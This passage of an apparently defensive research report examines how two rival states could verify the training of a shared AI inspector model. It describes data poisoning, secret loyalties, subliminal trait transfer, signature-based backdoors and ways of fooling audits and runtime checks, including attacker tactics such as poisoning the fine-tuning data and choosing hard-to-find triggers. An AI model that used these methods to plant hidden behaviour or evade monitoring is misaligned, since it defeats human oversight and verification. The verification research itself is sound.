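| Network taps and sampled proofs | The cryptography and the tap | Estimated at 2% to 10% of training, for much larger models | Commitments and hashes | Usually missed |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker and whoever has the machine | From a few percent to several times the training time | The program and hashes | Caught, unless someone has forged the statement |

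Repeating the whole training run relies on the fewest assumptions, so A and B should use it for everything both are allowed to see, which can include all of the pretraining.

For a third country without enough chips, sharing the re-runs with others seems more realistic than asking for a proof of pretraining. That country could check a signed statement from attested hardware with very little computing, but it would have to trust the chip maker and the trainer's guards. It could still ask for a statement as well as the re-runs, since a cheat would then have to defeat both.

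The case for zero-knowledge proofs is strongest when the training data are secret, because B can check a proof without the data or A's chips. But Liao and colleagues' scheme depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. States that expect such a computer soon would prefer proofs built mainly on hash functions, as in the tap proposal.

Any of these methods can prove that data B can't read has some property, but only if the parties can write a program that checks for it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove that an agreed classifier flags less than a set share of the data. A few hundred poisoned records could stay below that limit, and A, knowing the classifier in advance, could write records that it doesn't flag.

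## What a verified training run does not show

Both states can miss poisoned records even when each can read all the training data. If A's and B's runs produce the same hash, both know that the inspector's weights came from the agreed data, code and settings, but not whether the inspector will report a forbidden training run when it reads about one. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for Open-1B. Their audit doesn't remove the model's biases, but it shows which data could have caused them and would expose undeclared data.

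*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests, such as those of a hostile state, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The paper mentions a deployed model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. If A wants a secretly loyal inspector but can't tamper with the run, it has to put the loyalty into the specification, where the training data is the easiest place to hide it.

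### Poison in data that both sides accepted

Suppose A's engineers collect the pretraining text and B accepts it after a check. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that A would not need to corrupt much of it. The researchers trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, 250 documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

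The result was similar when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the inspector's size, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Teaching an inspector to overlook one kind of breach might take more examples than teaching a model to write gibberish, which is a simple behavior. Continued training on clean text also slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched a model from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that developers normally do afterwards. A would therefore do better to poison the fine-tuning examples, which come last.

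A joint review has little chance of finding 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining set. OLMo 2 1B was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 4 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. At a minute per document, reading them all would take about 33,000 working years. If B read a random million of them, it would have a 6% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, and would still have to recognize it. An AI reviewer could read everything, but if it wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, people would have to check 4 million documents.

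The joint coin toss offers some protection. A and B could agree on a pool of text ten times as large as they need and let the seed pick the tenth they use. If A had planted 250 documents in the pool, only about 25 would reach the inspector, so A would have to plant about 2,500 to get 250 through. This would also hinder outsiders, who can poison public text without either state's knowledge. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

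Fine-tuning data are much easier to review. Ten people could read 100,000 examples in about a month. Judging the examples would be harder, because one that A's experts mislabeled on purpose may look like an honest difference of opinion.

### How well filters and audits work

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave models with up to 32 billion parameters a hidden loyalty to one politician, then tried to detect it in the data and in the models' behavior. To check the data, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations for how concerning they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the top three was. These counts are small, and poison in the inspector's training data could be much rarer. If 250 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, a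 random sample of 100 would include at least one only 22% of the time, so the monitor should read the whole set.

The behavioral tests did worse. Five standard questioning techniques found nothing when the auditors did not know which politician the model served, even if they knew which situations activated its loyalty. When they knew the politician but not the situations, the techniques exposed the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts.

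B would start out knowing more than most auditors, since a corrupt inspector would probably favor A. It could test pairs of records that differ only in the name of the data center's owner. But auditors who tested Lamerton and Roger's loyal model saw it clearly favor its politician over others only when they also knew what situation activated the loyalty, and B would have to guess that situation.

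Filters can also fail when they have a full description of the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defenses on poisoned fine-tuning data, and none consistently stopped the attack. Unlike Souly and colleagues, the paper found that the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, so a large clean dataset may protect against some kinds of poison but not others.

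### Traits hidden in generated text

If A and B use a stronger model as a teacher, its text may pass on traits that no reader can find in it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the training.

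More worrying traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that gave harmful answers produce number sequences, then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of control models. Some of these answers called for crime and violence. When the teacher instead wrote correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the student's rate was about 8%.

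The effect normally requires a teacher and a student that started from the same or nearly the same weights. A toy model with two weights shows why. Suppose its output for the input (1, 2) is w₁ + 2w₂, and teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0). Learning a trait moves the teacher to (0.1, 0), so its output for this input becomes 0.1. One small training step toward that output moves the student to (0.01, 0.02). The input has nothing to do with the trait, but the student's first weight has moved in the same direction as the teacher's. A student that started at (1, 1) would have output 3, so copying the teacher would have lowered its first weight. Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough imitation step on any data never moves the student against the teacher's change.

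A and B should therefore choose a teacher built on a different base model from the inspector's. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), small changes such as shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text also destroy the signal. Both precautions could fail, because the poison in Draganov and colleagues' experiments passed between unrelated models and survived paraphrasing.

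Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in open models only when they trained small add-on matrices, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. This matters for the arrangement in which A proves that it trained an add-on on its secret records. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, suggest that the training method can also hide the effect. When they trained only the table that turns tokens into numbers, the effect appeared in models that had shown none.

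Hu and colleagues also found a way to read the hidden trait from the data. They look for the instruction that best explains the text. Let s* be the secret instruction the teacher followed, and s a guess. The average loss of the original model on the teacher's text, when the model follows s, is

loss(s) = constant + D(s*, s)

where D measures how far the answers under s differ from those under s*. D is zero if s is the true instruction, and under mild conditions only then. Trying every instruction is impossible, so the method works in three stages:

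1. Adjust a list of numbers that stands in for the instruction until the loss is as low as possible.
2. Ask the model to put that instruction into words.
3. Build the wording up sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

This method identified the teacher's favorite animal in 18 of 20 attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model, while asking GPT-5.4-mini to propose instructions never did. It also worked when the teacher's text was mixed with unrelated data, as long as the mixture still changed the student's behavior. Either state could run the method on a teacher's text before accepting the text. Nobody has shown that it finds a few hundred poisoned examples with a narrow trigger.

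*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies hidden traits from the change in the student model's weights, without access to the training data. If this method proves reliable, B could use it to look for hidden traits in the add-on that A trained on secret records, even if B can't see any of those records.

Ordinary examples can also have unexpected effects. Cloud and colleagues made their harmful teacher by fine-tuning it on code with security holes. Earlier researchers had found that such training makes a model misaligned far beyond programming. Nief and colleagues mention models that sometimes adopted an 18th-century persona after training on 18th-century bird names. A reviewer who checks examples one at a time will not notice such effects, because each example may be harmless.

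The inspector would learn from many examples of disguised logs and other misconduct. Cloud and colleagues' control model stayed aligned after learning from insecure code that the user had explicitly requested. Training on records labeled "breach" may be similarly safe, but A and B should test the inspector's behavior well beyond data-center records.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Even a simple trigger can be impossible to guess. There are about 10¹⁷ strings of 12 letters, and trying them all at a million a second would take 3,000 years. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2022 for a construction in which the trainer adds a small component to a finished network that checks digital signatures, the codes that prove who wrote a message. The component treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and if the signature is valid, the network gives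 the attacker's chosen answer. To find even one input on which the tampered and original networks disagree, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the scheme is secure.

This proof assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, and that the attacker can alter the network. Two matching training runs of an agreed design, started from a seed the parties chose together, rule out this backdoor. They also rule out the kind planted through the random numbers, which even a tester who has the weights cannot find.

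If no one had verified the training, A and B would have to suspect all 8 billion weights. With a verified run, a backdoor could come only from the agreed data and code, or from the existing base model if they used one. It is unclear whether training examples alone could teach a network to check signatures. Examples can teach a simple trigger, but the trigger then remains in the committed documents, where either state can look for it. B could list the phrases that occur in a few hundred documents and nowhere else. A could avoid this search by using a combination of common words as the trigger.

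The two states would also have the weights, which many auditors lack. Lamerton and Roger point to earlier work in which tools for reading a model's internal activity found hidden objectives that direct questions did not reveal. In other work, simple classifiers of that activity detected one type of backdoor. It is not yet known whether these methods work on models trained to evade them, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective or backdoor.

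*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* recommends developing verification tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find hidden flaws. For the inspector, this would bring many more reviewers to the data and code, but it would also show potential violators exactly which examples the inspector had learned from.

### When an honest inspector is wrong

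An inspector without any backdoor can still make too many mistakes. Suppose it screens a million computing jobs a day, ten of which are real breaches. If it catches nine of them and wrongly flags one honest job in a thousand, fewer than 1% of its 1,009 daily reports will be correct. For half the reports to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one honest job in 110,000.

A and B can measure some of these errors by each writing test records in secret, committing to them before training, and revealing them afterwards. If the inspector catches all of 300 test breaches, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 1% of breaches like those. They can infer little from this about types of breach that neither side thought of. A good score on clear cases also doesn't show that the inspector handles ambiguous ones well.

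Separate training runs also leave each state with a copy of the inspector, which it can use to test disguised logs in private. A and B could reduce this problem by limiting free text in the logs, since fixed fields such as power use leave less room for misleading wording.

The two states can also be wrong about the rules. Suppose they define a large training run by the amount of computing used in pretraining, and label all their examples accordingly. If a company later gets the same abilities from a small pretraining run and a long stage of reinforcement learning, the inspector will pass it. The inspector's own training was honest, and repeating it from the same specification would reproduce the error.

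### From the certified file to the running system

Matching training runs certify a file, and A and B need to know that the sealed facility is running that file. The usual check happens when the inspector starts:

1. The facility's computer copies the weights into memory and hashes the copy.
2. It compares the result with the hash that both states published after training.
3. It starts the inspector only if the two match, and uses the copy it has just hashed.

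Hashing the copy in memory stops someone from swapping the file between the check and its use. But the computer could be running software written to report a match whatever it had loaded. Attested hardware can sign a statement of which program made the comparison, though it has the weaknesses already described. Alternatively, several computers from different suppliers can each make the comparison independently.

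The weights are also only part of the system. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a model on number sequences from a teacher model that preferred wolves, using an instruction that identified the model being trained as ChatGPT. The trained model named the wolf in 98% of its answers when they kept that instruction, but in less than 1% when the instruction identified it as Qwen. The weights were identical in both cases, so their hashes would have matched.

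The states should therefore publish one hash for the whole running system:

R = H( H(weights) ‖ H(tokenizer) ‖ H(code) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(tools) ‖ H(settings) )

The tools include any list the inspector consults, such as the list of approved models. Anyone who can secretly add to that list can get a forbidden model approved without changing the inspector's weights, so both states should sign each new version. The settings include the number format, because operators often round the weights to fewer bits to save memory. The rounded file has a different hash, so each state must repeat the conversion itself.

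Reproducible arithmetic also lets B submit one of its own records and compare the facility's answer with the one from its own copy of the inspector. A single matching yes or no is weak evidence, since a doctored inspector would usually give the same answer. If the facility also gave B a hash of the inspector's raw output scores, B could detect almost any substitution.

The facility could run the certified inspector on B's records and a lenient one on A's. To catch this, B would need to submit test records that look like A's, through a channel that hides who sent them. The facility would then have to withhold the hashes for A's real records from B, because those hashes could carry leaked secrets.

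### Using the record after a failure

A verified training record is most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose B finds, two years into the agreement, that the inspector passes every record containing a certain phrase. B can search the committed data for the phrase and prove, with a short list of hashes, that the documents it finds were part of the training set. Without the training record, A could blame the trainer, a bug or an outsider.

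If each state signed its contributions before the toss, the record can also show which state supplied the poisoned documents. Even if A supplied them, it may have collected them from a website that someone else had poisoned.

If the phrase isn't in the data, either state can retrain the inspector without, say, the examples that A's experts labeled, and see whether the fault disappears. Fine-tuning is cheap enough for a state to do dozens of such runs. It should repeat each experiment with several seeds, since leaving out examples also changes the order of the rest, and small changes like that can alter a model's behavior even if none of the data is poisoned.

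Removing examples at random works less well. If 500 poisoned examples are spread through the data, removing half of the data at random still leaves about 250, which may be enough to preserve the backdoor. The states should therefore record the origin of every example, including which teacher model or expert produced it, so that they can remove one source at a time.

The chance of being traced later also affects the decision to cheat. A state that poisons the data has to consider future detection tools as well as today's, because its rival will still have the committed documents in five or ten years and can search them again with each new tool. This deters a state only if being discovered that late would still harm it. A state that expects the inspector to be obsolete in a year, or that needs to hide only one forbidden run, has much less to fear.
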